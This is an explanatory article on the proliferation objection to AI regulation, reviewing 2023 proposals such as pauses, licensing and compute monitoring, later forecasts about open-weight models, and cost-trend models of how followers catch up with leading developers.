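# The proliferation objection to AI regulation and the evidence on it since 2023

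## What the objection says and which proposals it is aimed at

The proliferation objection is an argument against regulating the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It holds that people in many countries will soon be able to build or copy capable AI models, that no regulator can reach all of them, and that rules binding only some developers are therefore futile. The argument took its present form in 2023, when researchers, companies and campaigners were proposing legal limits on who may train the largest models, and it is still made. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable, a model that the American company Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so it cut off everyone. Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) repeated the objection, arguing that rival leading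 models are at most a few months behind and freely downloadable ones less than a year behind, so a ban achieves only a short delay.

In steps, with the section that examines each one in brackets, the argument goes:

1. Reaching a given level of capability keeps getting cheaper (section 3).
2. So the number of developers who can reach it grows (section 4).
3. Followers arrive soon after the leaders (section 5).
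4. Followers do not need the leaders' cooperation (section 6).
5. No scarce input remains that a state could control (section 7).
6. Therefore rules that bind some developers do not reduce the danger (section 8).

Some of the five premises could be true while others are false. Training could get cheaper every year and still depend on chips that very few companies know how to make. The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption that delay is worth little. AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, one of the essays that made the objection in 2023, acknowledged that licensing might delay proliferation by a few years. Schneier on Security grants that a delay would help if governments used it to agree on a response, but sees no mechanism for getting them to agree.

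*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), a working paper from the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, gives the fullest recent statement of the objection. It relies mainly on the argument that AI development needs no scarce input. Koonin compares AI with nuclear weapons. A state that wants a bomb needs uranium or plutonium and reactors or enrichment plants, and inspectors can look for traces of these with satellites, seismometers and air samples. An AI developer needs chips that are on open sale and methods that researchers have already published. Koonin argues that a training run on rented machines looks like weather forecasting from outside, so for a determined actor "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice". Whether they will suffice depends on what the actor wants to build.

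### Training, weights and compute

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, plus a fairly short program that computes with them. To train one, the developer starts with random weights, has the model predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a body of text, and adjusts the weights slightly after every batch to reduce the error. According to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands of specialised chips with fast connections between them, running for weeks or months. Further rounds of training turn the text predictor into an assistant.

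Running a finished model, with its weights fixed, is called inference. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by two dozen researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, put the cost of creating the most advanced models of the day at tens of millions of dollars and called inference "vastly cheaper". Many more people can therefore afford to misuse a powerful model than to make one.

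All that spending leaves the developer with a file. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Copying the file doesn't require repeating any of the training. Anyone who has it can run the model, or train it further and remove its safeguards. But the leading models seldom run on consumer machines, as Anderljung and colleagues point out, so anyone with a copy will usually have to rent data-centre chips.

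An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner. Many writers call open-weight models "open-source", a little loosely. Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 3* notes that Meta published the weights of Llama 3 but not the training data or all of the code.

Developers and regulators measure the size of a training run in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb is:

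training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to run the token through the model, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out how the weights should change. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or roughly 6 × 10^24 operations (FLOP). GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* reports that the compute used to train leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, which works out to about four and a half times a year.

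A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The European Union's AI Act has one at 10^25 FLOP, so the model in the example would fall just under it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10^26 as one option, which would have cost close to $100 million or more at 2023 prices. They liked the simplicity of such a threshold. A developer knows before training starts whether a run will cross it, and a company that can pay for that much compute can probably pay for compliance too. But they also recognized that a fixed threshold would let through increasingly dangerous models each year, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. They tentatively suggested lowering the threshold by formula as benchmark scores improved. A harder problem to fix was that someone could take an open-weight model from just below the threshold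 and continue training it.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. "Near-frontier" has two meanings. It can refer to a model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far, a definition that *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) examines as an alternative to a fixed threshold. It can also refer to a model that can do what the leading models could do some stated number of months ago. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* uses this second sense when it reports that GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matches the best of the last generation of American models. That comparison doesn't show how much compute Z.ai used. The difference matters because the objection is about what models can do, whereas a compute threshold is based on the number of operations used in training, and a developer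 with good methods may be close to the frontier in capability but far from it in compute.

### The proposals of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US campaign group, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop quickly. The institute responded to the worry that other countries would catch up in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), saying that the request concerned a "very small pool of actors" and that six months was too short for anyone else to close the gap. That is a fair answer for a six-month pause, but it weakens as the pause gets longer, so the objection is stronger against permanent schemes.

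Licensing was the main permanent scheme. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new agency, licences and pre-release tests, according to the German broadcaster DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. Days later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international body, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities, with authority over every project above some threshold of capability or compute. Anderljung and colleagues distinguished a licence to deploy a model widely, like the approval a new drug needs, from a licence to develop one at all. They saw a case for licensing development because someone could steal a model before its release, but they thought any licensing was justified only for the riskiest work.

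Licences mean little if a developer can train in secret, so the third group of proposals concerned data centres. The institute behind the pause letter recommended, in *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), that governments monitor the use of compute at data centres and make access to large amounts of it conditional on a risk assessment. Shavit worked out how such monitoring might function:

- Software built into each specialised chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory.
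- The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors take a random sample of chips and check that the declared runs would really have produced the snapshots on them.
- Countries that make the chips track who owns them, so that nobody can build up a hidden stock.

Shavit agrees with Koonin that harmful and harmless training runs look alike from outside, since they use the same hardware. Shavit's scheme tries to get around this by making the chips store evidence of the training run. Shavit acknowledges that the scheme works only as long as the most dangerous models need large training runs, and that it cannot stop anyone from copying the weights afterwards.

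Critics grouped these ideas under the name non-proliferation, meaning any policy meant to limit who can build or hold models above some level of capability. Their objection is to control over development, and few of them opposed all regulation. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) favoured rules on high-risk applications and on disclosure. Koonin accepts rules on how people use AI within a country, and would require leading American laboratories to keep safety records open to a government body.

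### Three versions of the objection

People who make the objection often have different threats in mind, and the versions need different evidence.

One version of the objection concerns small actors such as criminals, hobbyists and start-ups. Matuschak, in *Preventing AI proliferation seems hard*, a short note of July 2023, expected steady advances in algorithms to keep lowering the barrier to "indie models". This version needs the strongest premises, namely that costs fall far enough for thousands of people to afford a dangerous model and that no bottleneck stops them. If both hold, even advocates of monitoring give up on it. Shavit says that policing small-scale training would require surveillance of people's personal computers, and rejects it on ethical grounds. The usual reply is that the most powerful models will keep advancing too. The Future of Life Institute expected chips and algorithms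 to improve but still thought that training the most powerful models would remain too expensive for all but the richest organisations.

The version of the objection about rival states does not depend on cheap training, because it requires only one government with money, engineers and enough chips. Koonin argues that states keep agreements while compliance is easy and defect when it is burdensome, and that AI's military advantages make defection more tempting. On this view, open societies would comply visibly while closed ones complied only if they chose to, so the treaty would end up restraining the competitors of the states that most worry its supporters.

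The Fable episode gave this version of the objection new examples. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) point out that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download one day after the American order, and that a day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own open model, built on one from the Chinese company Alibaba. They read both releases as responses to the order. But training a model takes longer than a day, so the timing is better evidence that substitutes already existed than that the order produced them, and existing substitutes support the objection more strongly. Graylin and Rosenwasser still want the United States to regulate its developers at home, and observe that China already does so.

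The last version of the objection is that nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has released them or a thief has posted them. The Centre for Future Generations treats the spread as irreversible. Matuschak adds that intruders break into valuable computer systems fairly routinely, and asks what former employees of the big laboratories might do. This version doesn't depend on whether anyone else could have trained the model, so it would apply even if training compute stayed scarce.

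Anderljung and colleagues collected five early cases of spread, which show how different the routes can be:

| Original model | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN (Nvidia, images of faces) | Nvidia released it openly, and fake social media accounts were using its faces later that year | Immediate |
| LLaMA (Meta, language) | Meta gave the weights to approved researchers, and users posted them on several websites | About 1 week |
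| ChatGPT (OpenAI, language) | Stanford researchers imitated it for under $600 by training LLaMA on outputs of an OpenAI model | About 3 months |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, language) | DeepMind developed Gopher, which scored higher on many benchmarks | About 7 months |
| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind, protein structures) | A group of researchers built and released a similarly capable model, OpenFold | About 2 years |

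The white paper warns that these cases are not necessarily typical. They also differ in kind. Only StyleGAN and LLaMA are cases of a finished model spreading beyond its developer. Gopher came from one of the world's best-funded laboratories, so it is no evidence about small actors. Alpaca, the $600 imitation, does look like a small actor's success, but it started from Meta's weights and OpenAI's outputs, and later research suggested that its method does not match the larger model's abilities.

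### The same premises, the opposite conclusion

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues accept most of the premises but conclude that governments should regulate earlier, or more widely. The "proliferation problem" is one of their three reasons for regulating frontier models, along with the difficulty of foreseeing what a model will be able to do and of making it safe to deploy. Since a model that gets out can reach criminals and hostile governments, whom no regulator can bind, they want rules to apply during development, while there is still only one copy to guard. In their summary of the paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager call non-proliferation "essential for safety, but difficult to achieve". The Centre for Future Generations uses the same reasoning to argue for limits on the open release of high-risk models and compulsory security standards for their developers. The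 Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) makes a related point about Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos, the less restricted version of Fable. It argues that one company's restraint lasts only until open models catch up, so what matters is whether restraint can become the norm.

Others conclude that the rules must be global. In 2023 OpenAI stated several of the objection's premises: the cost of building superintelligence was falling every year, the number of builders was rising quickly, and stopping them would take "something like a global surveillance regime", which might still fail. It gave these as reasons to go ahead under international inspection. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed much tighter limits, with a worldwide cap on the compute anyone may use to train a model and a multinational consortium for advanced AI.

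The two camps disagree mainly about the scarce input. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that compute is a better point of control than data or algorithms because governments can detect it and deny people access to it, which almost flatly contradicts Koonin's claim. Anderljung and colleagues admit that their scheme partly relies on training remaining expensive. They write that if millions of actors could build frontier models, more of the effort should go into regulating use and defending against dangerous uses. Koonin, who thinks the means of building capable systems are already beyond any government's control, recommends much the same.

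## What was forecast in 2023

Several people who made the objection in 2023 also made predictions about costs, followers or chips, and enough time has passed to check most of those predictions. They were writing about policy or business strategy and seldom spelled out what would prove them wrong, so it takes a little work to see what each was committed to.

### Falling costs and the limits of policing

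Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientists who write AI as Normal Technology, argued that licensing would "at most, buy a few years of time". A regulator that requires a licence to train models above a certain level of capability has to catch developers who ignore the rule, perhaps by making data centres report customers who use a lot of compute. They reasoned that this might work while training is expensive, but that chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, so the cost of reaching any fixed level keeps falling and eventually more organisations can afford it than a government can watch.

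Kapoor and Narayanan supported this with two figures. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44. And Falcon, one of the most capable open language models when they wrote, had needed only 384 Nvidia A100 chips for 60 days, which they estimated would cost less than $1 million. The sum is easy to redo:

384 chips × 60 days × 24 hours ≈ 553,000 chip-hours

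They gave Amazon's hourly price for the chip as $1.44 to $4.10, which puts the total between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. Their estimate is at the bottom of that range, which is reasonable because, as they noted, bulk buyers generally pay less than the hourly rate. It covers only the chips for the final run, not salaries or failed experiments. They also said the know-how was already widespread, since several groups had published their full code and training methods.

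Falcon's price is weak evidence of what it cost to reach the frontier, though. In July 2023 *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* rated the best open models as equal to the cheaper, second-tier commercial ones and below GPT-4, which may have cost around $100 million to train. Forecasting when a model like GPT-4 would become cheap to train requires a rate at which costs fall. The image-classifier figure, a factor of 44 in seven years, works out to a factor of about 1.7 a year. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost $10 million after a little over four years and $1 million after eight and a half. A regulator might manage to watch everyone able to spend $10 million on a model, but would find it much harder at $1 million. So "a few years" is right only if language models got cheaper faster than image classifiers had, or if policing becomes impractical while training is still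 quite expensive.

The forecast holds only if the cost of matching GPT-4 has fallen steeply and more developers can now match it than any plausible inspectorate could oversee. If the cost fell but only a few dozen developers matched GPT-4, Kapoor and Narayanan were right about the cost but wrong about enforcement. They also made a separate argument, which does not depend on costs falling, that licensing would do harm even if it worked, partly because thousands of applications built on one company's model would share its security flaws.

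### The leaked Google memo

A bolder forecast came from a leaked Google memo. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it on 4 May 2023 as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* on the website of SemiAnalysis, which analyses the chip and AI industries. SiliconANGLE's *Google and OpenAI struggling to keep up with open-source AI* reported that Bloomberg had identified the writer as the Google engineer Luke Sernau, and that Sernau had posted the memo internally in early April. Sernau thought that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", an advantage that competitors can't copy, and that open-source alternatives "can and will eventually eclipse" OpenAI unless it changed its attitude to openness.

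Sernau's evidence came from a few weeks of that spring. In early March someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA. By the middle of the month Stanford had released Alpaca, a version that follows instructions, and a programmer had LLaMA running at a usable speed on a MacBook. Then a group from several universities released Vicuna, a chatbot with 13 billion weights that Sernau reported cost $300 to train. The memo included a chart in which GPT-4 graded the answers of several models, with ChatGPT set at 100%. *Leaked Google document* (Willison, 2023) lists the scores: 68% for the original LLaMA, 76% for Alpaca, 92% for Vicuna and 93% for Google's own chatbot, Bard. Sernau labelled the step from Alpaca to Vicuna as one week. It was still very fast, but it took two and a half weeks, since the Vicuna announcement is dated 30 March.

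The technique behind much of this was low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and learns a correction to them. Each layer of a language model stores its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices, and LoRA writes the correction to a matrix W as the product of two much thinner ones:

adapted weights = W + B × A

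Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, together they hold 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. Thinner matrices reduce the count further, and Sernau put the reduction at up to several thousandfold. A correction of this kind cost about $100 to train and usually took less than a day. Its maker could also distribute it without Meta's weights, which avoided Meta's licence.

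Sernau's argument about competition also depends on the fact that LoRA corrections can be added together. One person can teach a model to follow instructions, another can add dialogue and a third reasoning, and the sum can change the model in ways that no single thin correction could. A company that trains a new giant model from scratch loses those additions. Sernau concluded that many people improving small models quickly would beat a few companies maintaining very large ones, and that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

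Patel and Ahmad published the memo with a note saying that they and the other researchers they had asked disagreed with it. Sernau also called the method of evaluating Vicuna "suspect" because it used another model as the judge. Two later comparisons used human judges. In one, people preferred an open model called Koala to ChatGPT, or had no preference, more than half the time. In the other, people preferred the open model Open Assistant 48.3% of the time and ChatGPT 51.7%. People chatting casually may not ask the questions that separate a good model from a slightly worse one, so these tests may understate the gap between the models.

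A larger problem is that the small models depended on models that large companies had already trained. Vicuna, like Alpaca, started from Meta's LLaMA weights, and it learned from conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online. Their success shows that improving a strong model is cheap, not that making one is. Sernau answered that the community no longer depended on LLaMA, because the chip company Cerebras had trained a family of models from scratch in late March. But those models followed the design of GPT-3, which was then three years old.

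Because the memo says only "eventually", no observation at a particular date can refute it. The natural tests are whether an open model leads on independent benchmarks and whether customers move their spending to open models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar prediction with a slightly firmer date in October 2023, writing that open-source models "will soon become unbeatable". A market on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, asked *Is LeCun right that open-source AI will soon become 'unbeatable'?* and set the end of 2025 as the date for judging. It would resolve yes only if it was decisively clear that open models were more powerful or more cost-efficient, either because they filled the leaderboards with closed models far behind or because they received most business spending on inference. The market resolved no. The criteria were strict, as some traders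 complained, and an open model that was nearly as good as the best closed one and much cheaper could have failed to meet them. An open model that is nearly as good may be enough for the proliferation objection. SemiAnalysis returned to the subject in August 2026 with *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), which measured how long open models took to close each gap.

### Two or three years behind

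Ian Bremmer, founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, who was then running the AI company Inflection, published *The AI Power Paradox* in *Foreign Affairs* in August 2023 (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023). They observed that three years after OpenAI released GPT-3, open-source teams had matched its performance with models less than a sixtieth of its size. They expected later models likewise to become available in open form "just two or three years" after the leading laboratories had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them.

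The forecast is extrapolated from a single model. It concerns models that anyone can download, so DeepMind's Gopher, which stayed closed, isn't evidence against it. The relevant test is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in capability.

How much a two-year lag matters depends partly on how fast the leading developers are advancing. Bremmer and Suleyman believed that the compute used for the most powerful models had grown tenfold every year for a decade. If so, an open model that matches a two-year-old closed model matches one trained with a hundredth of the compute now used for the most powerful models. GovAI's figures imply growth of about four and a half times a year, which would make the fraction a twentieth.

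They concluded that AI governance "can have no gaps" because models are easy to copy. Controlling the supply of chips might stop a country from training the best models, but a finished model needs far fewer chips to run, so the controls would do little once somebody had released or stolen it. They also thought a single dangerous model could do enormous damage wherever it came from. They therefore wanted rules for every country and every stage of the supply chain, from chip factories to users, with chips and data centres monitored using methods borrowed from arms control. They also wanted an international body with the power to take down any dangerous model uploaded.

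This reasoning comes close to the objection it was meant to answer, because anyone who accepts that a single gap makes governance fail, and doubts that governments will close every gap, has to conclude that governance will fail. Bremmer and Suleyman avoid this conclusion only by being optimistic about cooperation, which they admit few powerful groups wanted. Requiring governance to have no gaps also seems too strict. Rules that cover most developers could still help by delaying a dangerous model or making it rarer, unless one copy does as much harm as a thousand.

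If open models needed five years, regulators would have had more time than Bremmer and Suleyman forecast. If the models needed only six months, the forecast would also be wrong, but the objection to regulation would be stronger. Bremmer and Suleyman did not predict who would end up in control. They wrote that a few companies might keep their advantage, or that many smaller developers might overtake them.

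### Theft, money and borrowed computers

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, wrote *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* in July 2023. It began as a critical review of the *Frontier AI Regulation* white paper. Howard thought that an organisation shut out by a licensing scheme could still get a powerful model by stealing one, paying for its own training run, or training one on other people's computers.

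Model weights are files, and people who steal files for a living know how to bribe, blackmail and deceive the employees who guard them. Howard argued that the rules would undermine themselves by encouraging this theft. If the public may use the best models only through a restricted service, the few people with the full weights have a large advantage, because they can modify the model and use it to build better ones. That makes a stolen copy more valuable. Howard also feared the imbalance itself, and thought that groups with full access might become more powerful than any state.

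Howard put the cost of training a leading model at about $100 million and noted that even the smallest company on a list of the world's 2,000 largest had annual revenue of $7 billion. Training a model would take around 1.4% of that company's revenue for a year, and most governments could afford it too. This implies that companies and states outside the AI industry would train their own frontier models. However, they would also need engineers who know how to do it and a supplier willing to sell them the chips. Howard acknowledged that a model of a given size was getting cheaper to train while the leading models kept getting bigger, so $100 million might not be enough to train a frontier model for long.

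The proposal to pool computers was the most radical of the three, because it would defeat compute limits altogether. Howard pointed out that the chips used for training are the same kind used for gaming, and that gamers owned more computing capacity than the AI industry did. Volunteers could install a small program and lend their machines to a shared training run, as they had for Folding@Home, which simulates proteins, and SETI@Home, which searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life. The start-up Together Computer was already working on decentralised training.

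Training is harder to distribute than the work of those volunteer projects, which could be split into pieces that separate computers finished alone. In training, all the machines adjust the same weights, so they must keep exchanging updates. Sending one full set of 70 billion weights over a home connection of 100 megabits per second takes about three hours. In the standard method, the machines exchange updates after every batch, and a training run has many thousands of batches. Researchers can reduce the delay by compressing the updates or sending them less often. A fair test of Howard's claim is to compare the largest model trained over ordinary internet connections with the largest trained in a data centre at the same time.

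Howard argued that if all three routes are open, only surveillance of everyone's computers could enforce limits on development, so governments should regulate use instead. He also argued that developing a model cannot be a harmful activity, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. This second argument fits badly with the one about theft. If thieves can easily take a finished model, whoever trains it has created something that dangerous people may soon be using, whatever the developer intended. That is a reason to make developers at least guard their weights.

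### The case for concentration

Paul Scharre, of the Washington think tank CNAS, described the opposite trend in *AI’s Gatekeepers Aren’t Prepared for What’s Coming* (Foreign Policy, June 2023). He wrote that AI had until recently spread quickly, with models freely available online, but that large models had changed this. Only big technology companies could afford the hardware to train them, so power was concentrating in those companies. The magazine's editors, in their introduction to the issue, noted that Taiwan made nearly 90% of the world's high-end chips. They said that Scharre compared the competition over AI to the nuclear race and expected a rush for the materials used in computing hardware.

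Scharre did not claim to know whether AI would concentrate power, as nuclear weapons had, or spread, as smartphones had, but thought the global balance of power would depend on the answer. If hardware matters most, as Scharre reasoned, the developers near the frontier should be those with access to the most chips, and a few owners should hold most of the chips. A developer who reached the frontier with little hardware would be evidence against this reasoning, and several would be strong evidence.

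Another CNAS article, published in Foreign Policy in October 2023, doubted that governments could make use of this, because American export controls on chips were too easy to evade to reliably slow the spread of dangerous systems. Restricted buyers could smuggle chips, rent them through cloud services, or skip training and take a model that someone else had made. Smuggling and renting weaken control over who gets chips, but buyers still need chips to train a model. Someone who takes an existing model doesn't need chips to train it.

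Scharre's view and Kapoor and Narayanan's can both be right, because the price of a fixed capability can fall every year while the price of the best model rises. In that case, last year's capabilities spread widely and the newest ones stay with whoever owns the most hardware.

### What forecasters expected

The essayists gave no probabilities, but they are available from Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts on set questions into a community forecast. In autumn 2023, its users opened two questions that bear directly on the objection.

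Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (2023) asked whether a model at least as capable as the original GPT-4 would be widely available for download before 1 January 2025. It opened on 28 September 2023 and resolved yes. The published result shows only the final community forecast of 99%, made when the answer was already clear, so it does not show what people expected at the start. A similar Metaculus question, *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4*, was set to run to the end of 2026 and had also resolved yes by December 2024.

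The other question was harder, because the target moves. RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023), in *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1*, asked about the first day of several years in turn. For the first of these dates, 1 January 2024, the early forecast can be worked out from the score that the community received. Metaculus scores a forecast on a yes-or-no question as

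score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and it averages the score over the time the question is open. According to Metaculus, the community scored 91.8 on the 2024 date, which resolved no. Solving for p gives about 0.945. So between October and December 2023 forecasters put the chance of a frontier open-source model at the new year at only about 5%.

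| Date asked about | Community forecast of yes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2024 | About 5% on average, October to December 2023 | No |
| 1 January 2025 | 15% in late December 2024 | Yes |
| 1 January 2026 | 25% in late December 2024, 64% in October 2025 | Annulled |

The middle row is surprising because the community still thought a frontier open model unlikely days before the date, and the question resolved yes. On another Metaculus question, a smaller group of 18 forecasters had put the chance at 20%. The answer depends heavily on the meaning of "frontier", which the question's title does not define. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, an open model that Cloutier and colleagues later scored almost level with OpenAI's GPT-4o. But OpenAI had already previewed a stronger model, o1, so someone who counts only the best model as the frontier could reasonably have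 answered no.

Metaculus annulled the 2026 part in October 2025, before its date arrived. Annulment cancels a question without scoring anyone, so it isn't evidence for either side. But the rise from 25% to 64% shows that forecasters had changed their minds within a year.

Forecasters also followed a public leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. In *Will a non-proprietary LLM be in the top 5* (2023), Metaculus asked whether one would be there on 30 September 2023. The community's score implies an average forecast of about 21% over the preceding month, and the answer was no. No model, open or closed, took first place from GPT-4 until 26 March 2024, about a year after its release, according to the recorded result of NMorrison's *When will an LLM replace GPT-4 at the top* (2023).

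Taken together, these results suggest that forecasters were right to doubt Sernau's optimism in 2023 and then too slow to drop their doubts in 2024. But a question about whether a model is available for download tests only how soon followers arrive. It says nothing about who trained the model, what that cost or whose chips they used, and the objection makes claims about all of these. The essayists' predictions need the following measures:

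| Source | Prediction | Measure that tests it | Section |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as Normal Technology | Within a few years, too many developers can afford any given capability for a regulator to police them | Cost of training a model as capable as GPT-4, year by year; number of developers who have done it | 3 and 4 |
| Sernau's memo, in Patel and Ahmad | Open models eventually overtake those of Google and OpenAI | Difference between the best open and best closed models on the same tests | 5 |
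| Bremmer and Suleyman | Open versions arrive two or three years after the leading models | Capability lag of open-weight models | 5 |
| *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* | Large companies and most governments can pay for a leading model, and volunteers can train one on pooled computers | Number and kind of developers near the frontier; largest training run over ordinary internet connections | 4 and 7 |
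| Scharre, in Foreign Policy | Large models concentrate power in whoever can afford the hardware | Share of the world's AI chips that the largest owners hold; hardware available to developers near the frontier | 6 and 7 |

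## Why a given capability gets cheaper while the leaders move ahead

Old capabilities can get cheaper while the newest stay out of most developers' reach, because better chips and training methods help everyone who trains models, including the leading company. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a short formal model of this effect.

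### From dollars to performance

The model starts with i, the money a developer spends on computing for a training run. Chips turn the money into a compute budget b, counted in operations:

b = f_h(i)

The training method turns operations into performance p, meaning something directly measurable, such as how well the model predicts text:

p = f_a(b)

Putting the first equation into the second gives performance as a function of spending:

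p = f_a(f_h(i))

Over time, f_h rises because chip makers sell more operations per dollar, and f_a rises because researchers find ways to get more performance out of each operation.

Suppose a developer needs $10 million to reach some level of performance today. Next year the same $10 million will buy a better model, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. A smaller budget buys a worse model, so some sum below $10 million will then buy today's level of performance. They call this fall in the price of a fixed level the access effect. On a graph of performance against spending, the performance effect is how far the curve moves up, and the access effect is how far it moves left.

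The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic reported matching its performance for a tenth of the price.

Pilz and colleagues then imagine a giant company, a mid-sized firm and an individual, each with a fixed budget. The giant reaches a new capability first. After further improvements the mid-sized firm reaches it, and eventually the individual does. By then, the giant can achieve something better with the same budget. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI trends, applies the same logic to compute, arguing that a tenfold gap stays tenfold if both sides gain equally from a new technique.

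### A worked example

The figures here are illustrative. Suppose a model costs $100 million in compute to train. Each year better algorithms cut the operations needed to match it by a factor of 3, and a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations. The cost of matching the model then falls by a factor of 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 a year, and the time until it reaches $1 million is

ln(100) / ln(4.2) ≈ 3.2 years

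Meanwhile, the leaders increase the compute in their largest training runs 4.6-fold a year. This is consistent with Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which found four- to fivefold annual growth in data up to May 2024.

| Years | Cost of matching the original model | Compute in the leaders' largest run (original = 1) | Cost of that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 1 | $100 million |
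| 1 | $24 million | 4.6 | $330 million |
| 2 | $5.7 million | 21 | $1.1 billion |
| 3 | $1.35 million | 97 | $3.5 billion |
| 3.2 | $1 million | about 130 | $4.5 billion |

A developer with $1 million starts with a hundredth of the leader's compute and can eventually match the leader's original model. By then, the leader's largest run is about 130 times bigger than its original one, and both developers have algorithms that get about 34 times as much out of each operation. Measured in the operations the old algorithms would have needed, the small developer has gone from 100 times behind to roughly 4,500 times behind. Premise 1 of the objection can therefore hold throughout while the gap widens.

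The same gains make training runs harder for inspectors to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also assumes a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, and calculates that a model needing 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. Inspectors who could find only clusters of the original size would miss the later run.

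### When the lead shrinks and when it grows

A 4,500-fold lead in operations doesn't make a model 4,500 times as useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader in that field has almost nothing left to gain. Pilz and colleagues call this limit a performance ceiling. The leader's progress slows at the ceiling, while the followers continue to catch up. A ceiling can also be practical, as when a fairly weak language model already detects most of the harmful phrases a content filter is meant to catch.

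Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, worked out which measures of performance let followers catch up. They use effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose a follower's effective compute grows by a factor a each year and a leader's by a larger factor b. In the example, a is 4.2 and b is 3 × 4.6 = 13.8. The result depends on how performance rises with effective compute C:

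- If performance has an upper limit, both developers approach the same limit and the gap shrinks to zero.
- If performance rises with log C, the gap after t years has grown by t × (log b − log a), and it keeps growing.
- If performance rises with log(log C), which is extremely slow, the gap settles at a constant.

Fogelson and colleagues prove that, for measures that have no upper limit and grow smoothly enough, followers catch up only if performance rises more slowly than log(log C).

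People can often measure the same skill on a scale with a maximum or on one without. A software engineer who checks an AI agent's work every few hours cares about its success rate, which can't exceed 100%. Another engineer may care about the longest task the agent can finish alone, which has no maximum. Even a score out of 100 can hide improvement that has no limit. Going from 99% to 99.9% hardly changes the score but removes nine errors in ten, and under a standard scaling law it takes about 90 times the training compute just to halve the errors. So a chart of benchmark scores will eventually show the followers converging on the leaders, whether or not the difference that matters to users is shrinking.

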